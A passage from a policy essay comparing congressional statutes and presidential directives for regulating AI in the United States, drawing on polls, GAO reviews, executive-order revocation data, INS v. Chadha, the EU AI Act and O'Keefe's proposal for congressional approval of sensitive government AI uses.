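AI companies lobby both Congress and the White House. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The industry also persuaded the White House to shorten the proposed review period for new models. A company that lobbies Congress has to persuade many members, and opponents can often respond at hearings, whereas a private conversation with the president may be enough. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 survey of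 1,690 adults, 43% thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

Party loyalty is the strongest objection to Madison's argument. He expected members of Congress to defend its powers because those powers were also their own. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that members tend to defend their party instead, so Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls at least one chamber. Most members said nothing after two presidents failed to enforce the TikTok law, which fits this account, though the 99–1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws fits it less well. Party loyalty also weakens Posner and Vermeule's argument, because they count a president's own party among the political checks.

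A president's mandate is usually thinner than it sounds. In 2024 Trump won 49.8% of the votes cast, and about 64% of eligible citizens voted:

- 0.498 × 0.64 ≈ 32% of eligible citizens.

The Republican platform that year promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so Trump can fairly say that voters knew about that plan. He has a much weaker claim that they authorized him to withhold broadband money over state AI laws. Presidents also may not serve the whole country evenly. Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), cite research showing that presidents can steer disaster relief and grants toward the places they favor.

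Even with these defects, the licensing statute would have a stronger democratic claim than the licensing order, which would have only the president's mandate. The statute would have the approval of the House and the Senate, and normally also the president's consent and whatever mandate the president won in the election.

The best defense of the order is that requiring so many people to agree makes it easy to block a law most voters want. If Congress does nothing, unelected developers decide when to release their models. This serious objection to how Congress works gives presidents a good reason to use the powers they already have and to press Congress for more, but it doesn't transfer Congress's power to them.

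### AI in place of officials who can refuse

Presidents need other people to carry out their orders. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI could weaken that dependence. Soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the legal protections a president has, so they have strong reasons to refuse an unlawful order. An AI system that always obeyed would have no such reasons, and one system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. A president could then escape an important check without any change in the law.

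O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch thousands of criminals. But a malicious government could also use it against political opponents and tell it to ignore allies, and a defendant would find this very hard to prove.

Officials also keep Congress informed. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, note that a career civil servant's disclosure about military aid to Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. They add that people tend to trust AI recommendations even when they know the system may be wrong, so an agency that hands AI a small task may gradually hand it larger ones.

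The opposing view is that it is democratic for elected officials to control the bureaucracy. Voters choose a president partly to change what the government does. A civil servant who quietly delays a lawful policy overrides that choice and cannot be voted out. Roberts relied on similar reasoning when he held that presidents must be able to fire FTC commissioners. A dependable AI system would help presidents of either party do what they promised.

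This reply is convincing for lawful orders, but no election authorizes a president to break the law. The difficulty is telling the two apart. An official who receives a doubtful order can ask a lawyer, stall or resign in public, and a court may sort out the matter later. With an AI system, somebody has to decide in advance what it will refuse to do:

- If the developer decides, a private company can block a lawful policy, which was the administration's complaint about Anthropic.
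- If the president decides, the person whom the refusals should restrain also controls them.
- If Congress decides, the limits have public approval, but Congress cannot foresee every case.

The second arrangement is currently the most likely, because the D.C. Circuit's September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier over restrictions built into its model.

O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI by default in a few sensitive areas, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. A president who wanted to use a particular system there would describe it to Congress and ask for a law allowing it, much as presidents ask the Senate to confirm department heads. Agencies could still build and test systems without permission, and Congress could exempt narrow tools in advance.

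The ban would change who benefits from a deadlock. Today, where no law forbids it, a president can put a system into use and then veto any bill to stop it. Under the ban, he couldn't use the system until both chambers approved it. O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might block useful technology, but thinks that automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous. His proposal is most persuasive for investigations and prosecutions, which can deprive people of their liberty. A Congress loyal to the president might approve whatever he proposed, but its members would at least have to vote for it on the record.

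### Do voters punish presidents for acting alone?

Posner and Vermeule's theory depends partly on voters punishing presidents who go too far. Reeves and Rogowski tested this in three experiments with about 1,700 adults. Respondents read about three invented presidential candidates with no stated party. One wanted to allow medical marijuana, another to cut corporate taxes, and a third to send troops to Eastern Europe. The researchers randomly chose which respondents read that the candidate would "act without Congress", which read that he would work with Congress to pass a bill, and which read nothing about the method.

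The table compares acting alone with passing a bill, in percentage points:

| Policy | Change in support for the candidate | Change in approval of his handling of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Allow medical marijuana | −12 | −19 |
| Cut corporate taxes | −9 | −12 |
| Send troops | −3 (not statistically significant) | −6 |

The share who thought the candidate respected the rule of law fell by at least 16 points on every policy. The penalty was largest among people who agreed with the candidate's goal, which suggests that their objection to the method was not just an excuse to oppose the policy. Acting alone also did not make the candidate look like a stronger leader. The same researchers had already found low, stable support for unilateral powers in four national surveys (*Unilateral powers, public opinion, and the presidency*, 2016).

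Experiments with real presidents have found less public objection to unilateral action. For *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* (2024), Goehring and Lowande showed 4,350 citizens a text and photograph about Trump or Barack Obama and one of 15 policies in September 2020. In the text, the president took a position on the policy, worked with Congress on a bill or signed an executive order. Respondents did not rate the president lower for signing an order. Those who read about an order were about 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump, but this result is hard to interpret because it came partly from people who had read about Obama.

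About a week later, Goehring and Lowande told the 45% of respondents they could reach again whether the policy had succeeded. Approval of the president's handling of the issue was about 6 points lower among those told that it had failed.

Other studies also disagree. In *Executive Power in Crisis*, Lowande and Rogowski (2021) surveyed more than 8,000 adults during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no difference in how they responded to policies made by presidents alone and policies made through Congress. But in *Respect the Process*, Chu and a coauthor found that leaders in the United States and Egypt lost approval for acting alone, even among supporters of their own party.

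The most likely explanation is that people care about the method, but not much once they know who the president is. Goehring and Lowande's respondents thought a president who signed an order had less respect for the rule of law, but this did not change their overall rating of the president. Reeves and Rogowski's respondents were judging invented candidates and had little to go on besides the method. Most voters have already made up their minds about the president who issues an AI order.

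This leaves the political check weaker than Posner and Vermeule's argument requires. Voters may punish failure, but only if they hear about it. Goehring and Lowande cite a count showing that *The New York Times* mentioned only about 15 presidential directives a year between 2001 and 2018. Voters would find it even harder to judge the administration's unpublished framework for testing frontier models.

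### What polls on AI can settle

Most Americans want more AI regulation. In October 2026, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among Democrats, 74% wanted more, as did 61% of Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 68% thought the government had done too little.

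They agree much less about who should regulate AI. A December 2025 poll came closest to asking whether it should be Congress or the president. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports how 1,001 registered voters answered for Fox News:

- the tech industry: 28%
- state governments: 26%
- Congress: 24%
- the president: 11%

Twice as many voters chose Congress as chose the president, but most chose neither. About one in ten wanted no regulation. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that let voters assign responsibility to several bodies, 54% gave a great deal of it to the industry and 51% to the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). That poll did not separate Congress from the president.

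The wording of a question can change which level of government poll respondents appear to favor. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, and 15% said the states should. But Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed blocking state laws, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. Many people could want a national rule and dislike the politicians who would write it without contradicting themselves. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter AI safety rules, found that 84% of likely voters wanted Congress to ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. That shows strong support for action, but not that people prefer Congress to the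 president.

Trust also depends on who holds office. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency changed parties between the surveys, so many people were probably judging the current president rather than the office. A constitutional arrangement has to work under presidents whom either group distrusts.

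Neither the executive branch nor Congress has much public confidence on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% of 2,140 adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 57% of registered voters said the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to a Chinese-language report, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026). In May, 78% of 1,000 adults felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI (Verasight, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, 2026).

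A poll can test a politician's claim to speak for the public. If a president said voters had asked him to settle AI policy alone, the 11% in the Fox News poll would be good evidence against that claim. The evidence would be even stronger against members of Congress who said their constituents didn't want AI rules.

In June, 80% of adults surveyed by Verasight supported federal authority to block the release of a risky AI system. A president could cite that figure when asking Congress for a licensing law, but no official gains the authority until Congress passes one. Survey respondents also don't have to write the rule, pay for it or defend it at the next election. In Navigator's poll, respondents could choose three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside both government and industry, more than any other option. Nobody elects those experts, so Congress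 would have to give them a role by law.

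## Speed, expertise and staying power: how directives and statutes perform

If Congress would take years or get the technical details wrong, even someone who agrees that it has the better democratic claim might want a president to decide. Defenders of directives usually argue that presidents act faster and know more, while defenders of statutes argue that agencies take laws more seriously and that laws last longer. There is evidence on all four claims, but it supports none of them unconditionally.

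### Speed

The best recent example of presidential speed began in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that the company said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Trump signed his order on such models on June 2, at most nine weeks later, even though the White House had shelved a draft in late May. The policy also changed quickly. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" before the May draft, but both the draft and the final order ruled out licensing.

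In the order, the White House gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished the framework on the first working day after the deadline.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make and spread fake nude pictures of her. Hers was one of the cases that led to the bill, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced the following June. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House didn't vote before that Congress ended, so supporters had to start again in January.

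| Stage | Order on frontier models | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | April 2026 | October 2023 |
| Signature | June 2, 2026 | May 19, 2025 |
| Time from event to signature | At most 9 weeks | About 19 months |
| Whom it binds | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | Anyone who publishes such images, and platforms |
| Main provisions in operation | August 2026 | Criminal ban at once; removal duty in May 2026 |

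The president was much faster, but he didn't have to bind anybody outside the government. A fairer comparison is with Biden's attempt to do that in Executive Order 14110. If the trigger was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the timeline was:

- 334 days to the order + 448 days until Trump revoked it = 782 days, or almost 26 months.

By the end of that period, the rule that would require developers to file reports was still a proposal. Congress had criminal penalties for fake nude images in force about seven months faster, measured from the triggering event. These few cases aren't a representative sample, and the choice of trigger is debatable, but they suggest that a directive is much slower when it depends on an agency rule.

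Congress can also act quickly. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, and the TikTok law took 50 days from introduction to signature. Legislators agreed on what they wanted in both cases, as they did with the bill on fake nude images, which the House passed 409 to 2. They have not agreed on general rules for AI in the four years since ChatGPT came out. Directives have a clear advantage when a president needs federal staff to act within weeks. For imposing duties on private companies, their advantage depends mostly on how divided Congress is.

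### Do agencies do what they are told?

In December 2022 three Stanford researchers, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They listed what agencies had to do under Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020 and the AI in Government Act, then searched for public evidence that the agencies had done it. They could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements, and 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a required plan describing their powers to regulate AI. Some agencies may have done the work without posting it, so actual compliance was probably higher.

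The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had access to internal records when it reviewed 23 large civilian agencies for *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five supplied complete information about every use. Two agencies had listed projects that turned out not to be AI.

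One failure in that review involved guidance that both a statute and a presidential order required. The AI in Government Act gave the Office of Management and Budget 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. That deadline passed in September 2021, and the office still hadn't issued the guidance when GAO reported in December 2023. It did so on March 28, 2024, two and a half years after Congress's deadline but on the last day of the 150 days allowed by Biden's order. The guidance left out a template that the statute required.

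GAO's next review, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it checked from Biden's order. But the order contained more than 100 requirements, and GAO had picked ones that were due by March 2024 and had clear deliverables. Three of the 13 only required officials to set up or convene a group, and two only required them to "consider" something. The result shows that agencies can meet short, specific deadlines when the president is watching, but it offers little evidence about the order's harder tasks.

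Agencies moved more slowly once that pressure eased. By July 2025 they had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations from the 2023 review, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). Trump's budget office had by then told agencies to share what they learned about buying AI, but GAO found four of them, including the Defense Department, unprepared to do so, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). The budget office's guidance can also be incomplete. GAO asked experts about privacy problems in government AI and found that the guidance fully addressed only two of ten, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

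None of these reviews compared an order and a statute that demanded the same thing, so they can't show which one agencies obey better. The late guidance suggests that a legal duty may go unfulfilled until the White House takes an interest in it. A president who ignores a statute is breaking the law, but agencies rarely face consequences for missing a reporting deadline.

### How often presidents revoke orders

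Presidents can revoke an executive order with a signature, but they usually don't. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied orders issued since 1937 and found that an order was more likely to be revoked when a president with different views took office. Orders tended to last longer if the president who issued them faced a Congress controlled by the other party, perhaps because such orders are more moderate.

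Extending her data to January 2021 brings the total to nearly 6,500 orders. Leaving out ceremonial ones, such as those creating medals:

- Presidents have never formally revoked about 74%.
- The chance of revocation during the next presidential term is about 11% on average.
- A successor from the other party raises that chance by about 4.5 percentage points.
- If the president's party controlled Congress when the order was signed, the chance is about 3 points higher.

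A controversial AI order would be less safe from revocation than these figures suggest. Many of the surviving orders are routine, and others no longer have any effect but were never revoked. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders at once, which account for about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's original data. Her main results are weaker without them. Presidents may also be revoking their predecessors' orders more aggressively. Barack Obama revoked nine of his predecessor's orders after taking office in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven in 2017. On January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

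What an order does also affects how long it lasts. Presidents have revoked 21% of orders that move, alter, give away or assign government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. A successor gains less from revoking an order whose effects are already permanent. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered the recall of some military equipment from local police, including tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the military had already destroyed much of the equipment, and police forces didn't get more of it.

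For AI, this means a president can sometimes make a lasting choice alone. A successor could easily cancel an order about how agencies should test chatbots, but if a president ordered the government to publish the weights of a powerful model it owned, nobody could take them back. The usual reassurance that voters can replace the president and reverse the policy does not apply to such an order.

### What survived Executive Order 14110

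In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 with one line in a long list. This ended Biden's instructions but did not automatically undo what agencies had already done. Trump told two advisers to review those actions, and three days later he signed a second order that required its own review. The law firm Skadden explained that the second order did not automatically repeal existing policies either.

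Much of the agencies' work was already finished by then, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. The fate of the rest depended on what kind of work it was:

| Product of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Finished documents, such as a guide to the risks of generative AI | Stayed available |
| Proposed rule on reports from frontier developers | Never became final |
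| Proposed rule on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services | Not final when Biden left office; Trump's regulatory freeze then paused it |
| Guidance on how agencies use and buy AI | The budget office replaced it in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and annual lists of AI uses |
| AI Safety Institute | Survived under new names |
| Changes to a 2015 emergency order on cyberattacks | The underlying emergency stayed in effect |

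The institute survived partly because it had never depended on the order. Biden's administration announced it a day after he signed the order, but created it under the Commerce Department's existing powers. It also had the support of more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, which had backed writing it into law, according to ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. ARI had helped lead that coalition, so it was not a neutral observer, but it correctly expected some version of the institute to continue.

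This fits *Persistent Unilateral Action*, which uses a mathematical model rather than a count of orders. In the model, a president's action can strengthen a weak interest group and soften its opponents' stance, so the policy outlasts the president. Companies found government testing useful and defended the institute. They had much less reason to defend a duty to report their training plans, whose legal basis Republicans in Congress had attacked. An AI directive that gives companies something they want may therefore last longer than one that only restricts them.

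Trump left Biden's later order on building AI data centers in place in January 2025, but revoked it that July and issued his own.

### The National AI Initiative Act, six years on

The obvious comparison is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, in the same defense bill that contained the definition of AI. The act set up a White House office and an advisory committee, and provided for AI research institutes and a guide to managing AI risks. Two presidents of different parties have since taken office, and the act's requirements were still in force when GAO listed them in 2025.

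The Act's survival shows the value of a statute, because a new president couldn't cancel it on the first day. But it was also easy to keep because it mostly supported research and coordination, which few people opposed. Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 survived the change to Biden for similar reasons, and GAO still counted both among the current requirements. A better test of a statute's staying power would be an AI law as contentious as Biden's order, which Congress has not passed.

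A statute's results can also change without any change to its text. Congress required the risk guide but left its contents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July 2025 Trump's AI action plan recommended removing the guide's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. He could have the contents revised but couldn't relieve the institute of its duty to have a guide. The initiative is due to end in 2031 unless Congress extends it.

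This difference would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to build a testing laboratory to meet the licensing requirement. If the requirement came from a directive, it might disappear at the next inauguration. An opposing president could not abolish a requirement set by statute, but could still decline to enforce it, as with TikTok.

### Who has the experts?

Congress once had its own experts on technology. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, governed by a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. The office produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. By 1995 it had about 140 employees and cost roughly $22 million a year. Republicans, who had just won control of both chambers and promised to shrink government, stopped its funding. Critics called its reports slow and said other bodies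 could do the work. The office closed that September.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House tried to provide $6 million in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

GAO gradually took over part of the job. It began publishing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. For *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), one of its latest studies for Congress, GAO reviewed research, interviewed officials and companies, and held a several-day meeting of experts. It set out 16 policy options, including one to keep uncertified autonomous AI out of important security functions. It also warned that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging how well generative AI can attack or defend a computer system.

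That is good general advice, and a member of Congress who read it would be wary of writing a fixed test into law. But GAO published the study in November, five months after Trump's order, and most members could not learn from it how a particular model had performed in the government's classified tests. The executive is much better placed to know what a new model can do this month.

Its advantage depends on few people, however. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024, far less than a single frontier developer spends. The institute's successor still had no permanent leader in November 2026. Members of both parties sponsored bills to establish the institute in law, but none passed before Biden left office, so its size and tasks depend heavily on the administration.

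The Pentagon has a similar problem. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the department's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. At that point the department counted 378 uses of AI. According to GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), the military services and other branches of the department do much of the detailed work, so the shortage is less alarming than it sounds. Still, GAO was concerned enough to suggest that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

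The need for expertise is therefore a good reason to let an agency make technical judgments, but a weak reason for a president to make them personally. An agency's experts can advise on a rule under a statute just as well as on an executive order, and Congress can protect their posts and budget, which a directive cannot do.

### When gridlock or an outdated law changes the answer

A statute's staying power is a drawback when the law becomes outdated. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 lets investigators obtain some emails without a warrant once a provider has stored them for more than 180 days. The rule made some sense when storage was expensive and people rarely left messages on a provider's computers. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

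A federal appeals court had already ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and the Justice Department then made it a general practice to get one. The executive could do this without new legislation because the 1986 law permitted warrantless searches but didn't require them. A directive is better than a statute in such cases because a president can protect people immediately by declining to use a power. But if the 1986 law had given investigators too little power, a directive could not have given them more.

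Gridlock can also make a directive last longer than planned. In 2012, after Congress failed to pass a law for immigrants who had arrived as children, Obama began deferring their deportation. Trump tried to end the program in 2017, but the Supreme Court stopped him in 2020 because officials had not properly explained the decision. In early 2025, the program still covered more than 500,000 people. They had been able to work and study for years, but they had no permanent legal status, and opponents were still challenging the program in court. If Congress stayed deadlocked on AI, companies could face similar uncertainty for a decade under a temporary directive.

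## Writing an AI law that keeps Congress in charge

Congress can lose control of an AI law on the day the president signs it. If it later dislikes how an agency uses a power, it needs a new statute to take that power back. The president can veto that statute, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. Members therefore have the most influence while they are writing the law.

### Five choices, in order

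Congress should itself decide the questions that engineers can't answer: whom the law binds, which harms count, and how long a useful product may be delayed to prevent them. It also has to define its terms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized one proposed framework for basing its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions on "severe risk" without defining the phrase. It compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, under which officials still hadn't settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later.

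Congress should let an agency set the tests and technical thresholds, but it can limit the agency's choices. For example, a law might let officials raise or lower a computing threshold by up to a factor of ten and require a new vote in Congress for any larger change.

Congress can choose the president, a department, a commission, private auditors or a court to carry out the law, and can divide the work among them. The Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies but not to the president personally.

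Putting an end date on a power forces the executive to ask Congress for more time. An end date can also end a safeguard that Congress wanted to keep, so the drafters should decide separately for each part of the law whether it should expire.

For half a century, Congress had an easy way to take back power it had delegated to the executive branch, the legislative veto, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983.

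### Why one chamber cannot veto an agency's decision

Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974, but the immigration statute allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a suspension. In December 1975 the House canceled Chadha's and five others, without debate or a recorded vote.

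In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, which is what a law does. The Constitution allows Congress to make law only by passing the same text in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later the Court affirmed rulings against vetoes that needed both chambers but bypassed the president, including a veto over FTC rules.

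Justice Byron White dissented. He counted nearly 200 statutes with some form of legislative veto and thought Congress now had to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control over the details. White was right that the ruling would weaken Congress. The law on national emergencies had let the two chambers end an emergency by themselves, and in 1985 Congress had to replace that provision with a resolution that the president can veto. But the old method was flawed too, since in Chadha's case a handful of members decided his future and nobody had to vote on the record.

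Congress still writes provisions that require an agency to get a committee's approval before spending money in certain ways. These provisions have had no legal force since *Chadha*, but agencies often comply because the same committees write their budgets.

### The tools that remain

These tools differ mainly in what happens when Congress does nothing:

| Tool | Result if Congress does nothing | Effect of a presidential veto |
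|---|---|---|
| Sunset (an expiry date) | The power ends | Can block a renewal, but that also ends the power |
| Required approval vote | The executive's proposal never takes effect | Can block only an approval |
| Congressional Review Act | The agency's rule stays | Protects the rule |
| Spending limit | An annual limit runs out with the spending bill | Blocks the limit, along with the rest of the bill |
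| Reporting duty | The executive keeps its power | None, once the duty is law |

A sunset clause gives Congress real leverage only if the executive wants to keep the power. In March 2020 a Patriot Act power to collect business records expired because Congress and the president could not agree on renewal terms. Sunsets also give leverage to people with unrelated complaints. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped hold up a long-term renewal of the law.

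An approval vote is allowed under *Chadha* because the approval is itself a law. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, suggested after the ruling that Congress could require such votes and use its own rules to guarantee that they happen quickly. The House has passed several versions of a bill that would require approval votes for every major agency rule, but none has become law. Voting on every major rule would overwhelm Congress with technical questions, so approval votes make more sense for a few decisions that are hard to reverse.

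The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can cancel a rule by passing a resolution that opponents in the Senate cannot delay indefinitely with a filibuster. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form. But the president can veto the resolution, and usually does when the rule comes from his own administration. Congress has never overridden such a veto, so the Act mostly helps a new president and a friendly Congress erase rules issued late in a predecessor's term. The Act doesn't cover executive orders.

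Spending limits, such as the rider on embryo research and the ban on moving Guantánamo detainees, have worked better against presidents. Reporting requirements are the weakest tool, judging by Hegseth's six incomplete letters on Anthropic. Congress could strengthen them by providing that an official who fails to send a required report loses the related power until he sends it.

### The European Union's version of the veto

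The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives lawmakers something close to the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that threshold and certain other parts of the law through "delegated acts".

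Under Article 97, the Commission must send each delegated act to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member governments. Either body can block it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Blocking an act requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a weighted majority of governments in the Council. Either body can also revoke the delegated power. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

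The method is lawful in Europe because the EU's treaties provide for it, and the Commission cannot veto an objection. Congress could copy the five-year term but not the power of one chamber to block a measure by objecting. The European control also doesn't cover the Commission's implementing acts, a separate kind of measure that national representatives supervise and the Parliament cannot block.

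### O'Keefe's approval scheme, step by step

The default ban that O'Keefe proposes for sensitive government uses of AI is the fullest recent plan built on approval votes. It concerns what the government does with AI, not what companies sell. It would work like this:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Many agencies would have none.
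2. A statute bans AI in those uses unless Congress has authorized it. Officials who willfully break the ban, and vendors who willfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
3. The same statute exempts low-risk classes of AI, such as narrow tools, and allows development and testing. Congress funds prototypes generously, so that vendors will take part despite the risk of rejection.
4. The president sends Congress a detailed application. It describes the models, the safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, and which later changes the agency may make.
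5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress amends the proposal and votes on it as an ordinary bill. It can add an expiry date or provide that breaking any condition voids the approval.
6. If the bill becomes law, the agency may use that system. The ban stays in place for every other one.

O'Keefe favors reviewing individual systems because Congress cannot foresee all the design choices that make an AI system safe. A statute could not usefully define good character, but senators already judge the character of nominees at confirmation hearings. They could similarly question officials about a particular AI system. The list of permitted changes is essential because an agency may want to update its software every month and could not wait for a new law each time. The list resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical devices.

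To do this work, Congress would need experts who don't report to the president. O'Keefe suggests a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, as a successor of sorts to the Office of Technology Assessment. It would have majority, minority and some nonpartisan staff, with more money for the majority but firm protection for the minority. Its staff would have security clearances and computers for examining classified systems. Splitting the staff by party would give both parties something to lose by closing the office, though it may look like a defect in a scientific office. Republicans closed the Office of Technology Assessment when they took control of Congress.

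O'Keefe thinks gridlock is perhaps the best objection. Congress is unpopular and polarized, and it might leave the government without useful technology because members could not agree or did not understand it. Lenhart (2026) strengthens the objection in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, noting that committees have just over half the staff they had at their peak in the early 1990s. She argues that with fewer specialists, Congress writes narrower bills and relies more on lobbyists.

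O'Keefe calls these concerns reasonable. He replies that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be worse, and that detailed control has precedents. Early Congresses specified the number of troops and even their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in large defense purchases. He admits that new staff and money probably won't make Congress more active.

O'Keefe's reply addresses Congress's lack of knowledge about AI better than its deadlock. CAIRO could explain a system to members who wanted to vote, but it couldn't make party leaders schedule the vote or stop a Senate minority from filibustering. Congress has at times promised presidents a vote on trade agreements by a fixed date, and it could do something similar for AI. Those trade votes allowed no amendments, however, and O'Keefe wants Congress to amend. One compromise would give committees a period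 to make changes, then guarantee a vote by simple majority. Each chamber can change its own procedures, so this guarantee would still depend on members keeping it.

### The 2026 proposals and who would hold the power

The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, as Trump had requested in his order on state AI laws. It is a set of recommendations rather than a bill. It recommends that Congress override burdensome state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child protection, and leave oversight to existing agencies and industry standards instead of creating a new AI regulator. Most decisions would therefore stay with developers and with agencies that the president directs.

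Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. According to Roll Call, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest labs would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

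The draft would also have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum protections states now provide into a federal maximum. The three-year limit partly addresses his objection, because Congress would have to vote again to keep states out. But a state that lost its safety law could not regulate development during those years, even if the federal standards proved weak.

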